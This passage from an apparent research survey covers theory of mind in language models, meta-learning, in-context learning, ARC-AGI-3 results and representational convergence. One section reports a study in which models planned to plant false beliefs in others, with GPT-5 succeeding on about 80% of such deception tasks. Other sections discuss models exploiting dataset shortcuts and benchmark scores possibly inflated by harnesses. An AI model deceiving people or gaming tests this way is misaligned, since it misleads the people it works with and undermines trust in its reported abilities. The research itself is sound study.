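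Agents with theory of mind (k above 0) prevailed across a wide range of settings, but only if their reasoning was imperfect and the game offered larger, uncertain gains later. With the settings that best matched human players, two levels of reasoning were the most common and more than three were rare, even though reasoning carried no penalty. Most agents also started out too optimistic about how long their opponents would wait, and their reasoning partly corrected for this.

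Other models have produced different results. The summary cites a 1993 model by Stahl in which smarter players did no better than the rest, because an agent that happens to take the right action earns as much as one that works it out. *What Drives People's Choices in Turn-Taking Games, if not Game-Theoretic Rationality?* (2017) describes simulations by De Weerd and colleagues in which agents earned more with one level of reasoning than with none, and more still with two. All these researchers built the ability to reason about others into their agents, so their models show when that ability would be useful but not whether training would produce it.

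### A false-belief test and its altered version

Psychologists test theory of mind in children with *false-belief tasks*, which ask about somebody who is mistaken. In one such task, Nora finds a bag she has never seen before. It is full of popcorn but is labeled "chocolate", and she can't see inside. The right answer to what Nora thinks is in the bag is chocolate, so somebody who reports what is actually there will get it wrong.

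Suppose the bag is transparent. Nora can see the popcorn, so the right answer is popcorn. Anyone who always goes by the label would get this version wrong. In a third version, the bag is opaque but Nora filled it herself, so she knows it contains popcorn. The table shows how four ways of answering would do.

| Way of answering | Opaque bag | Transparent bag | Nora filled the bag |
|---|---|---|---|
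| Report the contents | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Report the label | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Report the label unless the bag is transparent | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Work out what Nora knows | Right | Right | Right |

The altered versions are useful only alongside the original. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) cites two criteria for a valid test: the other person's mental state must differ from one's own, and no simpler process should be enough to pass. The transparent bag fails the first criterion because Nora's belief is true. It also fails the second, because a model that knew nothing about minds could pass by reporting the bag's contents.

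A wrong answer about the transparent bag is also ambiguous. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that language models trained only on text have never seen a transparent bag. A model might understand that people believe what they see but not realise that Nora can see the popcorn. Asking whether Nora can see what is in the bag would help show whether the model's mistake is about what she sees or what she believes.

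### From Kosinski to reasoning models

In early 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that theory of mind might have emerged in large language models without anyone designing it. For the version published in 2024, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new false-belief tasks, so that models couldn't have memorised the answers. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do.

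But new stories don't rule out shortcuts. Tomer Ullman replied in 2023 by making small changes to the tasks, such as the transparent bag. GPT-3.5 passed many of the original tasks but failed the altered ones, often still attributing the original false belief to the character. Ullman concluded that the models were probably not using theory of mind. The two results are compatible, since Kosinski showed that the models could solve new tasks of a familiar kind, and Ullman showed that their method failed when the usual answer was wrong.

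Strachan and colleagues (2024) compared models with people on a wider set of tests that also covered irony, indirect requests and faux pas (remarks that cause offence because the speaker doesn't know something). According to Cuzzolin, LLaMA2 outperformed people only on the faux pas test. A model that nearly always answered that the speaker didn't know would do well on such a test, so this result needs the same kind of check as the popcorn bag test.

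Newer models are less easily misled by altered tasks. De Haan and colleagues wrote new tasks based on Ullman's alterations, because newer models might have seen the originals in training. They gave these and older psychological tests to models including GPT-5 and Claude. Models that reason before answering handled altered tasks and changes in wording better. This weakens Ullman's objection as it applies to current models.

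The researchers think these models have become more reliable at finding answers that earlier models could already find some of the time, rather than learning a new form of reasoning about minds. Developers trained the models' reasoning largely on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, so if that training made them better at false-belief tasks, it is still a case of transfer. The comparison can't establish that the training caused the improvement, because most of the models also differed in other ways. Claude was the only one whose reasoning the researchers could switch off.

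### How a language model tracks beliefs

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, looked inside Llama-3-70B for the mechanism that tracks characters' beliefs. They wrote short stories in which two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla then fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model has to say what a character believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if the character couldn't know.

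The model gives each character, container and drink a marker for whether it came first or second, rather than carrying the word "coffee" through the story attached to Carla's name. At the word "coffee", it stores the markers for Carla and the cup together with the marker for the second drink. When asked about Carla and the cup, the model matches their markers and retrieves "second drink". It then looks back for the second drink and retrieves "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrieval steps a *lookback*.

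They tested this explanation by activation patching. In one story, the right answer was coffee, the second drink. In another, it was tea, the first drink. The researchers copied the activations at the last token of the tea story into the coffee story. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea", as it would if the activations held the answer itself. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the coffee story, so the copied activations must have represented something like "the first drink" instead of "tea".

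This is strong evidence because the explanation predicted a surprising answer in advance. The effect also appeared when the researchers copied all the activations at that token, so it didn't depend on a flexible search for the right part to copy.

Another mechanism handles what characters can see. When a story says that Bob can observe Carla, the model creates a marker at that sentence and later uses it to retrieve information about what Carla did. Copying activations from a story where Bob can see Carla into one where he can't changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink. In the early layers, copying the activations at the sentence about seeing was enough, and in the later layers, copying those at the question was enough. Between layers 24 and 31, changing the answer required copying both, which fits a lookback that connects the two.

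Most of these mechanisms aren't specific to minds. Matching Carla and the cup to the coffee is the same kind of task as remembering which box holds which object. For theory of mind, these models may therefore rely partly on skills they also use for world modelling, with an extra step to track who saw what. However, the stories were very simple, and the researchers studied only cases that the model got right. The experiments don't show how a model infers a desire, or a belief that the story doesn't state.

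### Teaching theory of mind by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning could in principle teach theory of mind directly, by rewarding right answers to questions about mental states. Sarangi and Salam (2025) tried this in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind via Reinforcement Learning*, training Qwen2.5-7B on every combination of three datasets: Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM.

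The model improved greatly on the kinds of question it had practised, but not on others. Training on FANToM raised its accuracy on true-or-false questions about beliefs from 27% to 91.5%. Its accuracy at listing the characters who knew something, in the same kind of conversation, fell from 43.0% to 40.9%. On OpenToM, a dataset that none of the models had trained on, the seven trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model when it reasoned step by step.

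The strangest result was on the Hi-ToM benchmark. A first-order question is about where Anna thinks the beans are, a second-order question is about where Anna thinks Ben thinks they are, and so on. The table shows the model's accuracy in percent before and after training on the first three orders.

| Order of question | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| First | 65.8 | 73.3 |
| Second | 48.3 | 77.5 |
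| Third | 29.2 | 86.7 |
| Fourth | 34.2 | 94.2 |

After training, the model did best on the fourth-order questions, even though they should be the hardest and it had never practised them. Sarangi and Salam suspected that it was exploiting a pattern in the dataset.

In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found such a pattern in Hi-ToM. The answer is nearly always the place where the object was when the first person named in the question left the room. For example, to answer where Anna thinks Ben thinks Carla thinks the beans are, a model only needs to check where they were when Anna left. This rule gets 95% of all questions right and 99% of third- and fourth-order questions. They found shortcuts in four of eight popular datasets, including all three that Sarangi and Salam had used for training. Questions about the locations of objects, or people's beliefs about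 those locations, were more prone to shortcuts than questions about intentions.

The earlier failure may therefore be due more to the data than to reinforcement learning. Zhong and colleagues trained the same model on datasets in which they had found no shortcuts. On OpenToM, its accuracy rose from 46.4% to 89.1% with reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning. It reached 83.1% when they trained it to imitate correct answers, and 78.7% with reinforcement learning but no reasoning. They also report that reinforcement learning with reasoning improved results on datasets that the model hadn't trained on. When they trained it on ExploreToM, which has shortcuts, its accuracy on Hi-ToM fell from 43.6% to 35.3%.

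These results support one premise of the claim about convergent skills, that training teaches a skill only when no shortcut is good enough. They also show how hard it is to know whether a shortcut exists. Researchers had used Hi-ToM and FANToM as tests of theory of mind for years before Zhong and colleagues discovered many of the shortcuts by asking a language model to look for them. A dataset that passes this check could still contain others.

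### Answering questions and using the answers

A model can correctly predict what someone will do and still fail to act on that prediction. The position paper *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes *literal* theory of mind, which is how well an agent predicts others, from *functional* theory of mind, which is how well it acts given what they will do. False-belief questions measure only literal theory of mind. The paper measures functional theory of mind by regret. If a buyer correctly predicts that a seller will accept $80 but offers $100 anyway, the buyer has literal theory of mind, but its regret is the $20 it overpaid.

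*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models could plan and act to give others particular beliefs. Deception requires giving someone a false belief. Judging by the study's statistics, GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks involving false beliefs, people on 55%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 48% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 34%. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller model, never succeeded. At least one model can therefore use knowledge of others' minds better than people do, but the models differ far more than we would expect if they shared a single skill.

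Researchers have also tested what kind of training leads agents to use knowledge of others. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each of 100 rounds, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns a player more in that round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple fixed strategies chosen at random. The agents were not told which opponent they faced.

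The agents learned to work out an opponent's strategy from its moves and adapt to it during the game. An opponent could exploit this by rewarding them just enough to keep them cooperating while taking more than its share. When two agents tried this on each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and they ended up cooperating. Agents ended up defecting if they trained only against another learner, or if the researchers told them who their opponent was, since they then had no need to infer it.

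The agents inferred a strategy rather than a mind, since each fixed opponent was just a list of five probabilities for cooperating and had no beliefs to model. Inferring that another agent is similar to oneself can also help agents cooperate. In the evolutionary simulations in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025), cooperation emerged among agents that cooperated with others they inferred to be like themselves. The idealised agents of Meulemans and colleagues can cooperate with an exact copy even in a single round, because each treats its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do.

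Varied partners don't always produce this kind of inference. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and signals it to Bob with one of four actions. Bob gains a point for a right guess, loses one for a wrong guess, and can also decline to guess. Each Alice has her own code. Bob learns the true number after every round, so he could work out the code within a few of the 16 rounds. But a random guess loses half a point on average, so a Bob who hasn't learned to decode scores better by never guessing.

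As the number of different Alices in training grew, a single agent playing Bob increasingly settled on one fixed way of playing instead of adapting to each partner. Ni and colleagues think a fixed policy is easier to find, because adapting takes several strategies and a long memory. They got better results by training a separate network to infer a partner's intentions and then choosing a strategy to match. This also worked better in Overcooked, a cooking game for two players who have to coordinate. But the researchers had defined the possible intentions in advance, such as picking up an onion, and had given the network the correct labels. Ordinary training on the game had not produced this inference.

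## Meta-learning

The agent playing Bob would have had to learn each new partner's code during the game, using a procedure acquired in training. Meta-learning therefore involves learning at two speeds. The slow kind is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights over many tasks. The fast kind happens within one task, while the weights stay fixed and only the network's memory changes. That memory is the summary a recurrent network carries forward or, in a transformer, the input so far and the activations computed from it.

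Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, give the example of mazes. An agent that trains in only one maze learns the route through it, but an agent that trains in many different mazes can't memorize the route through a new one in advance, so it does better if it learns how to explore.

The neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick, one of the paper's authors, has said in an interview that this is unavoidable when a system has a memory, reinforcement learning shapes how it uses that memory, and it trains on a series of related tasks. Without a memory, what happened earlier in a task couldn't affect what the system does later. With only one task, the weights could store the answer. If the tasks had nothing in common, no single procedure would help with all of them.

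These conditions create an incentive, but "can't stop it" is too strong because training may not find the procedure, and it didn't for the agent playing Bob.

Learning within a task can also appear when nobody has divided the training data into tasks. Ortega and colleagues consider an agent that learns from one endless stream of observations. If the agent's memory has a limited number of possible states, it must keep returning to at least one of them. Each stretch between returns starts with the same memory state but in a different situation, so it is like a new task for the agent. Developers can't easily control what the agent learns to learn this way, and the paper calls this an open problem in AI safety.

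### The best predictor for a family of tasks

Suppose training picks a task θ with probability P(θ), and that task produces a sequence of observations x with probability P(x | θ). A predictor gives the sequence a probability π(x), so its loss is −log₂ π(x). Its average loss over all tasks is

Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_x P(x | θ) · (−log₂ π(x)) = −Σ_x P(x) log₂ π(x)

where P(x) = Σ_θ P(θ) P(x | θ) is how often x occurs across all the tasks together. The task disappears from the right-hand side because the loss depends only on the sequence. A standard result in information theory says that this loss is lowest when π(x) = P(x).

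P(x) may look like a fixed average over tasks, but a predictor that uses it adapts as it goes along. Its forecast for the next observation is

π(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) = Σ_θ P(θ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) · P(xₜ | θ, x₁…xₜ₋₁)

Each possible task implies its own forecast, and the predictor weights these forecasts by how probable each task is, given the observations so far. The weights start at P(θ), known as the *prior*, and shift by Bayes' rule toward tasks that make the observations more likely. The belief states that Shai and colleagues found in transformers follow the same rule, but here the hidden state is the task itself, which stays the same for the whole sequence.

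Training can produce predictions that follow Bayes' rule without anyone programming the rule into the network. Among all the training sequences that begin with the same ten observations, more will come from tasks that often produce this beginning, in exactly the proportions that Bayes' rule gives. A network that learns what usually follows these observations has therefore taken into account their evidence about the task.

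The derivation assumes that the network can represent the best predictor and that training finds it. The amount of data also matters. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), which uses computer programs as the tasks, points out that the predictor with the lowest loss on a finite set of training sequences reproduces the frequencies in that set. If the set is small, that predictor has only memorised it.

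### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose each task is a coin with its own fixed bias, and a network has to predict the next flip from the flips so far. If the training coins have every bias from 0% to 100% equally often, the best forecast is

P(heads) = (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

After 8 heads in 10 flips, this gives a forecast of 9/12, or 75%. That is below the observed 80% because more of the possible biases lie below 80% than above it.

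Now suppose half the training coins are fair and the other half land heads 90% of the time. A fair coin produces any particular sequence of 8 heads and 2 tails with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098. For a biased coin, the probability is 0.9⁸ × 0.1², or about 0.0043. The coin is therefore 4.4 times as likely to be biased as fair, which makes the probability that it is biased 0.815. The best forecast is

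0.815 × 0.9 + 0.185 × 0.5 ≈ 0.83

The two forecasts differ after the same ten flips because each network's prior is the distribution of coins it was trained on. Each forecast is optimal for that prior.

The prior matters less as evidence accumulates, as long as the prior includes something close to the truth. The table shows what happens with a coin that lands heads 70 times in 100 flips.

| Training coins | Forecast after 8 heads in 10 | Forecast after 70 heads in 100 |
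|---|---|---|
| Every bias equally often | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Half fair, half 90% heads | 0.83 | 0.50 |

The second predictor allows for only two kinds of coin, a fair one and one that lands heads 90% of the time. The fair coin is about 1,260 times as likely to give these 100 flips, so the predictor assigns it a probability close to 1. If the coin keeps landing heads 70% of the time, further flips will push that probability even closer to 1.

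To make these forecasts, a network needs to store only the number of heads and tails so far. Twenty flips can produce about a million different sequences, but only 21 different head counts. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on sequences of ten flips. Its memory states formed a grid much like a table of these counts, in which a head followed by a tail led to nearly the same state as a tail followed by a head.

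### What trained networks learn

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory on 14 tasks simple enough for them to calculate the Bayesian solution. Ten were prediction tasks like the coin example. The other four were two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines without knowing how much each pays. The trained networks' predictions were almost identical to the Bayesian ones, and in the bandit tasks the networks earned about as much as the best possible policy.

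The researchers also compared the networks' internal states with those of the Bayesian solution. They trained a second network to translate one set of states into the other, and found that the translated states led to similar outputs. The networks' behaviour is better evidence that they had learned the Bayesian solution, because the translator was flexible, with three hidden layers, and the states of untrained networks were often about as easy to match. According to *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), later work found that transformers can reach this solution too.

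In all these tests, the researchers could generate as many new tasks as they wanted. A developer with a limited set of tasks needs to know whether a network will learn a method that also works on tasks outside that set.

### Recognising a task or learning it

There are two main explanations of in-context learning. One is that the model recognises a task from its training, and the examples in the input only show it which task to retrieve. The other is that the model runs a general learning algorithm on the examples, which can work even if the task is new. For example, a model might recognise a cipher that shifts every letter by three places, but it would have to work out an unfamiliar cipher like the one in the victim's diary.

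In Bayesian terms, the two explanations differ only in the prior. A model that recognises tasks assigns all its prior probability to the tasks in its training data, while a general algorithm spreads it over every task of a certain kind. The two make nearly the same predictions on familiar tasks, so researchers have to test on new tasks to tell them apart.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of different linear equations used to train a transformer. Each task was an equation with eight unknown coefficients, and the transformer had to predict the equation's output for new inputs after seeing up to 16 noisy examples. If the equations come from a fixed list, the best method is to average those on the list, giving more weight to the ones that fit the examples better. Ridge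 regression, a standard statistical procedure that doesn't need a list, is the best method for new equations.

With up to about 64 training equations, the transformer behaved as if it were using the list, and it did badly on new equations. With more equations, it moved towards ridge regression. The effect of training on more examples of each equation depended on whether the number of equations was above a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768. More examples moved the network closer to ridge regression above that threshold and closer to using the list below it.

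When the list is finite, averaging over it always gives the lowest possible training loss. Above the line, the network no longer reached that loss, and it could solve new equations only because it had not found the best solution for its training data. The Bayesian derivation can't explain this by itself, because the limits of the network and of training also matter. Larger networks needed more equations before they generalised, and a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the number needed.

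Raventós and colleagues found the dividing line in about the same place when they trained a small network four times as long, but later results suggest it is less fixed. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula implies that with any finite list, a large enough network will eventually return to memorising if training continues. Gibson and colleagues' networks needed only about 94 Markov chains to learn the general rule, so the number needed also depends heavily on the type of task. Those networks could develop circuits for both methods, so both explanations can be true of a single network.

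This is probably also true of language models, though nobody can list the tasks in their training text. Raventós and colleagues note that this text contains very few examples in the format people use for in-context learning, so a model that could only recognise tasks should do badly on many prompts.

### Learning by acting

In a prediction task, the network receives observations whatever it does, but an agent has to choose actions that produce useful information, and it may have to give up some reward to do so.

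Ortega and colleagues describe two ways to train such an agent. One is to have it imitate experts who already know which task they face. The agent doesn't know this, so it learns to choose each expert's action with the probability that it is facing that expert's task. With this strategy, called Thompson sampling, the agent tries plausible actions and drops those that fail, but it doesn't generally earn the most reward. The other is to reward the agent for its total score over the task. The agent then earns the most by finding the best balance between exploring and using what it knows, but this balance is harder to learn because there is no expert to copy.

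Training also has to score the agent over a long enough period for exploration to improve its results. Suppose a box has four buttons, one of which opens it, and the agent can press one button per attempt. If training scores each attempt separately, pressing the same button every time is as good as any other policy, with a 25% chance of success. If training counts whether the box opens within three attempts, the agent has a reason to remember which buttons have failed. Trying a new button each time gives it a 75% chance of success, compared with 58% for pressing at random.

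*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) applied this idea to language models. Its method, LaMer, trains a model on rewards that extend over several attempts at a task. Between attempts, the model reflects on the feedback it got and changes its approach without updating its weights. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning often failed to explore or to learn from their mistakes. Compared with that training, LaMer improved performance by 11% on Sokoban, 14% on Minesweeper and 19% on Webshop, a simulated online shop. It also did better on harder and unfamiliar tasks.

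DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, presented in 2023, had already shown that this kind of training can work on a large scale. It trained in an extended version of XLand, where objects could turn into other objects when they touched, often by rules that the agent couldn't see. It got several attempts at each task and kept its memory between them. On new tasks, it tried combinations in early attempts and used the results in later ones, improving about as quickly as people did. It adapted without any change to its weights, whereas the original XLand agents had needed further training to adapt to hard new tasks. It did better with a larger network, a longer memory and more varied training tasks. However, the new tasks had the same physics and controls as the training tasks.

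### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out both the goal and what the actions do by playing. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that people with no prior knowledge solved all 135 games, while the leading models all scored below 1%.

The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with a person:

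score for a level = (human actions / model actions)², up to a maximum of 1

The human baseline is the second-best result among ten first-time players. If that player needs 10 actions, a model that needs 20 scores 25% and one that needs 100 scores 1%, so a model that tries everything will score poorly.

Scores rose very quickly. The table gives them in percent for two setups that differ in what a model can keep between moves. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard setup keeps only notes that the model chooses to carry forward. The other, called a provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work.

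| Model | Scores reported in 2026 | Standard setup | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | 0.26 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8 | 38.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2 | – |

The December scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. OpenAI measured the 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol itself, using its own software. This score may not be directly comparable with the earlier 7.8%, because the rise between them is almost fivefold, while OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes a threefold improvement.

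ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The model wrote down the rules of each game in its own shorthand, then used them to keep track of the game and plan its moves. It therefore built a world model during the task, a case that the theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't cover. But the score counts actions, not computation, so a model could score well by reasoning at great length about each move. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000.

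Critics argue that the highest scores owe too much to the *harness*, the software that passes observations to a model and stores its history. Constantin (2026) makes this objection to the 99.9% score in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The harness clearly matters, since the same model scored 37 points lower without it. But learning within a task depends on memory, and a setup that discards the model's reasoning after each move removes part of that memory. The harness preserves the model's own work and doesn't add advice about the games.

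François Chollet, who devised the benchmark, draws a similar distinction. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts general-purpose settings that are open to all users, but not software that contains knowledge of the benchmark. An earlier test shows why. With a hand-designed harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness was built for and zero on an unfamiliar one, so the harness's designers had done much of the learning.

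### Where learning within a task breaks down

A task far from the training distribution can mislead a model the way the 70% coin misled the second predictor. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 attempts at ARC-AGI-3 games by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%. The models often mistook an unfamiliar game for one they knew, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted their moves on the wrong rules instead of learning the new game's rules.

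Newer models may still rely on recognition, even though they score much higher. Anthropic built Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move, so it can hardly have learned them from play. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

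Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though the results can't show what data Anthropic used. Such training would be legitimate in meta-learning, since a network gets a useful prior by practicing on related tasks. But a high score would then show that the model can learn new games of this kind, and would be weaker evidence of how it would handle other kinds of tasks.

Long tasks are difficult because there is more to remember. The coin is an easy case because the order of the flips doesn't matter, but when order matters, the number of histories a network has to tell apart can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Ortega and colleagues also warn that a network may fail on sequences longer than those it trained on, because training never tested its memory at those lengths. The large gaps between the two ARC-AGI-3 setups suggest that even the best models still have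 trouble selecting what to record for later.

Exploration can fail during training or during a task. If a door opens only after the right sequence of six moves, with four options for each, an agent that moves at random will open it about once in 4,096 tries. Training then has almost no successful exploration to reinforce. During a task, an agent can make useful discoveries but fail to combine them. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, Opus 4.7 had discovered how to rotate a container by its fourth step and how to pour paint by its sixth. It never worked out that, to reproduce the target picture, it had to line up the container before pouring.

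Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) object more broadly, in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, that AI models learn "essentially nothing" once deployed, because human experts have to collect new data and retrain them whenever conditions change. They argue that a larger training set can't solve this, since the real world keeps changing and always contains cases the data left out.

They wrote this in March 2026, when no leading model could score 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Models that work out the rules of a new game by playing it are clearly learning something after deployment. The objection still applies once the game is over, because the weights stay the same. Unless someone saves the model's notes or retrains it, the model has to work out the same game again the next time it plays.

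## Whether different models end up with the same skills

Two models can both learn a new game by playing it and still work quite differently. The claim that hard training gives models the same general skills is strongest if different models end up with the same version of each skill, and there are theoretical reasons to expect this.

### Why hard tasks might leave fewer solutions

In 2021 Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins used the term *contravariance principle* for the idea that the harder a task is, the fewer systems can do it. For example, many different programs could recognise a detective story, perhaps by looking for the word "inspector", but far fewer could name the culprit.

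If a harder task means one that rules out more systems, the principle is true by definition. But it only concerns how many systems remain, not how similar they are. A task could rule out almost every system and still leave two that have little in common.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, go further. They propose that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared way of representing data, one that reflects the statistics of the world behind the data. This would be a case of *representational convergence*, the tendency of separately trained networks to encode the same inputs in similar ways. They give three reasons to expect it:

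- Every additional task or piece of data rules out some representations, so a network trained on more of them has fewer left to choose from.
- If there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it.
- Networks tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to be stronger in larger networks.

The argument from size depends on the argument from simplicity, because a larger network can also express more unusual solutions. But networks don't always learn the simpler solution. In experiments by Wurgaft and colleagues, wider networks memorised more of their training tasks.

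Huh and colleagues also prove that convergence happens in an idealised world. Some networks learn to tell whether two things occurred close together, and training them pushes the similarity between two items towards

log [P(a given b) / P(a)]

Suppose forks appear in 10% of scenes, but in 40% of scenes with spoons. The ratio is 4, so the similarity, its base-2 logarithm, is 2. A network trained on photographs and one trained on descriptions would arrive at the same number if each photograph and each description captured everything about its scene. Real data don't meet this condition. For example, it is hard to convey the statement "I believe in the freedom of speech" in a photograph.

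### Comparing nearest neighbours

Researchers can compare two networks by checking whether items that produce similar activations in one also produce similar activations in the other. They can't compare the activations one by one, because the 300th activation in one network has no particular connection to the 300th in the other.

Suppose an image network receives five photographs and a text network receives their captions. For each item, the table shows which two others each network places closest to it.

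| Item | Nearest in the image network | Nearest in the text network | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | Wolf, fox | Sled, wolf | 1 |
| Wolf | Husky, fox | Fox, husky | 2 |
| Fox | Wolf, husky | Wolf, husky | 2 |
| Skis | Sled, fox | Sled, husky | 1 |
| Sled | Skis, fox | Husky, skis | 1 |

The networks share 7 of 10 neighbours, for a score of 0.7. With n items and k neighbours for each, two unrelated networks would score k/(n − 1) on average. Here that is 2/4, or 0.5, so 0.7 is only 0.2 above chance.

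Huh and colleagues used this measure on images and captions from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of vision models. The highest score was only 0.16, meaning that the two networks shared about 16% of their neighbours. With 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours for each, chance would give about 1%. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

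They also compared 78 vision models and found that models that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to one another than weak models did. In another test, more detailed captions made the representations of language and vision models more similar, which suggests that part of the difference between them comes from information the captions leave out.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) argues that later work has largely not examined the choices behind this method, such as the number of items. Among 1,024 varied pictures, a husky's nearest neighbours may be the few other dogs, so two networks could agree just by sorting pictures into rough categories.

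### What was left after calibration

Huh and colleagues' measure compares only nearest neighbours, while other common measures use the similarities between all pairs of items. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that network size can inflate these scores even when two networks have nothing in common.

Wide networks can get high similarity scores by chance. With many more activations than items, even random activations produce a high score on a measure such as linear CKA, which compares the two networks' full tables of similarities between items. Depth can also raise the score, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper pair has more chances to score high by luck.

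To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images, then repeated the whole comparison, including the choice of the best layers. They did this many times to find the score c that unrelated data would exceed only 5% of the time, and rescaled the real score:

calibrated score = (observed score − c) / (1 − c)

Anything below c counts as zero. If a pair of networks scores 0.50 and c is 0.45, the calibrated score is only 0.09.

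Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of language and vision models. Before calibration, linear CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with how good the language model was. Afterwards, the correlation was 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. For the nearest-neighbour measure, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. They conclude that better models increasingly agree on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

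They describe this as convergence on local structure only. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the comparison changed two things at once, because the nearest-neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while measures like CKA are global and depend on them.

You and colleagues therefore added a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, they found the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the items, then counted how many links two networks shared. Suppose the image network in the example links husky to wolf, wolf to fox, fox to skis and skis to sled, and the text network links husky to sled instead of fox to skis. The two networks share three of four links, for a score of 0.75.

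On the same collection of 204 pairs, this global measure also rose with model size after calibration, and its correlation with the nearest-neighbour score was 0.968. The researchers then gave each shared neighbour or link less weight the more the two networks disagreed about its length:

weight = exp(−|log(distance in A / distance in B)| / τ)

A smaller τ is stricter. If two distances differ by 10%, the link keeps 91% of its weight when τ is 1 and 39% when τ is 0.1. With τ at 0.1, the local score fell to 39% of its original value and the global score to 35%. Some fall was inevitable because the formula can only reduce a score, but stricter settings also flattened the rise in both scores with model size. Models therefore seem to converge on which items go together, both among close neighbours and across the whole collection, but much less on how far apart the items are.

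Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) explain this in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* by modelling each representation as a sum of a few attributes, such as "furry" and "four-legged". Two networks that recognise the same attributes will both place a husky close to a wolf, because the two animals share many attributes. But the distances will differ if one network gives "furry" more weight than the other.

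They also found that language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common words than rare ones. The disagreement was roughly proportional to 1/√f, where f is a word's frequency, as it would be if each model were estimating the same thing from a limited sample. So two models may agree closely about dogs but much less about a subject that rarely appears in their training data.

The language models in the 204 pairs came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, which are several years old, so the results don't show whether the trend has continued in today's models.

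### Networks that predict the same world

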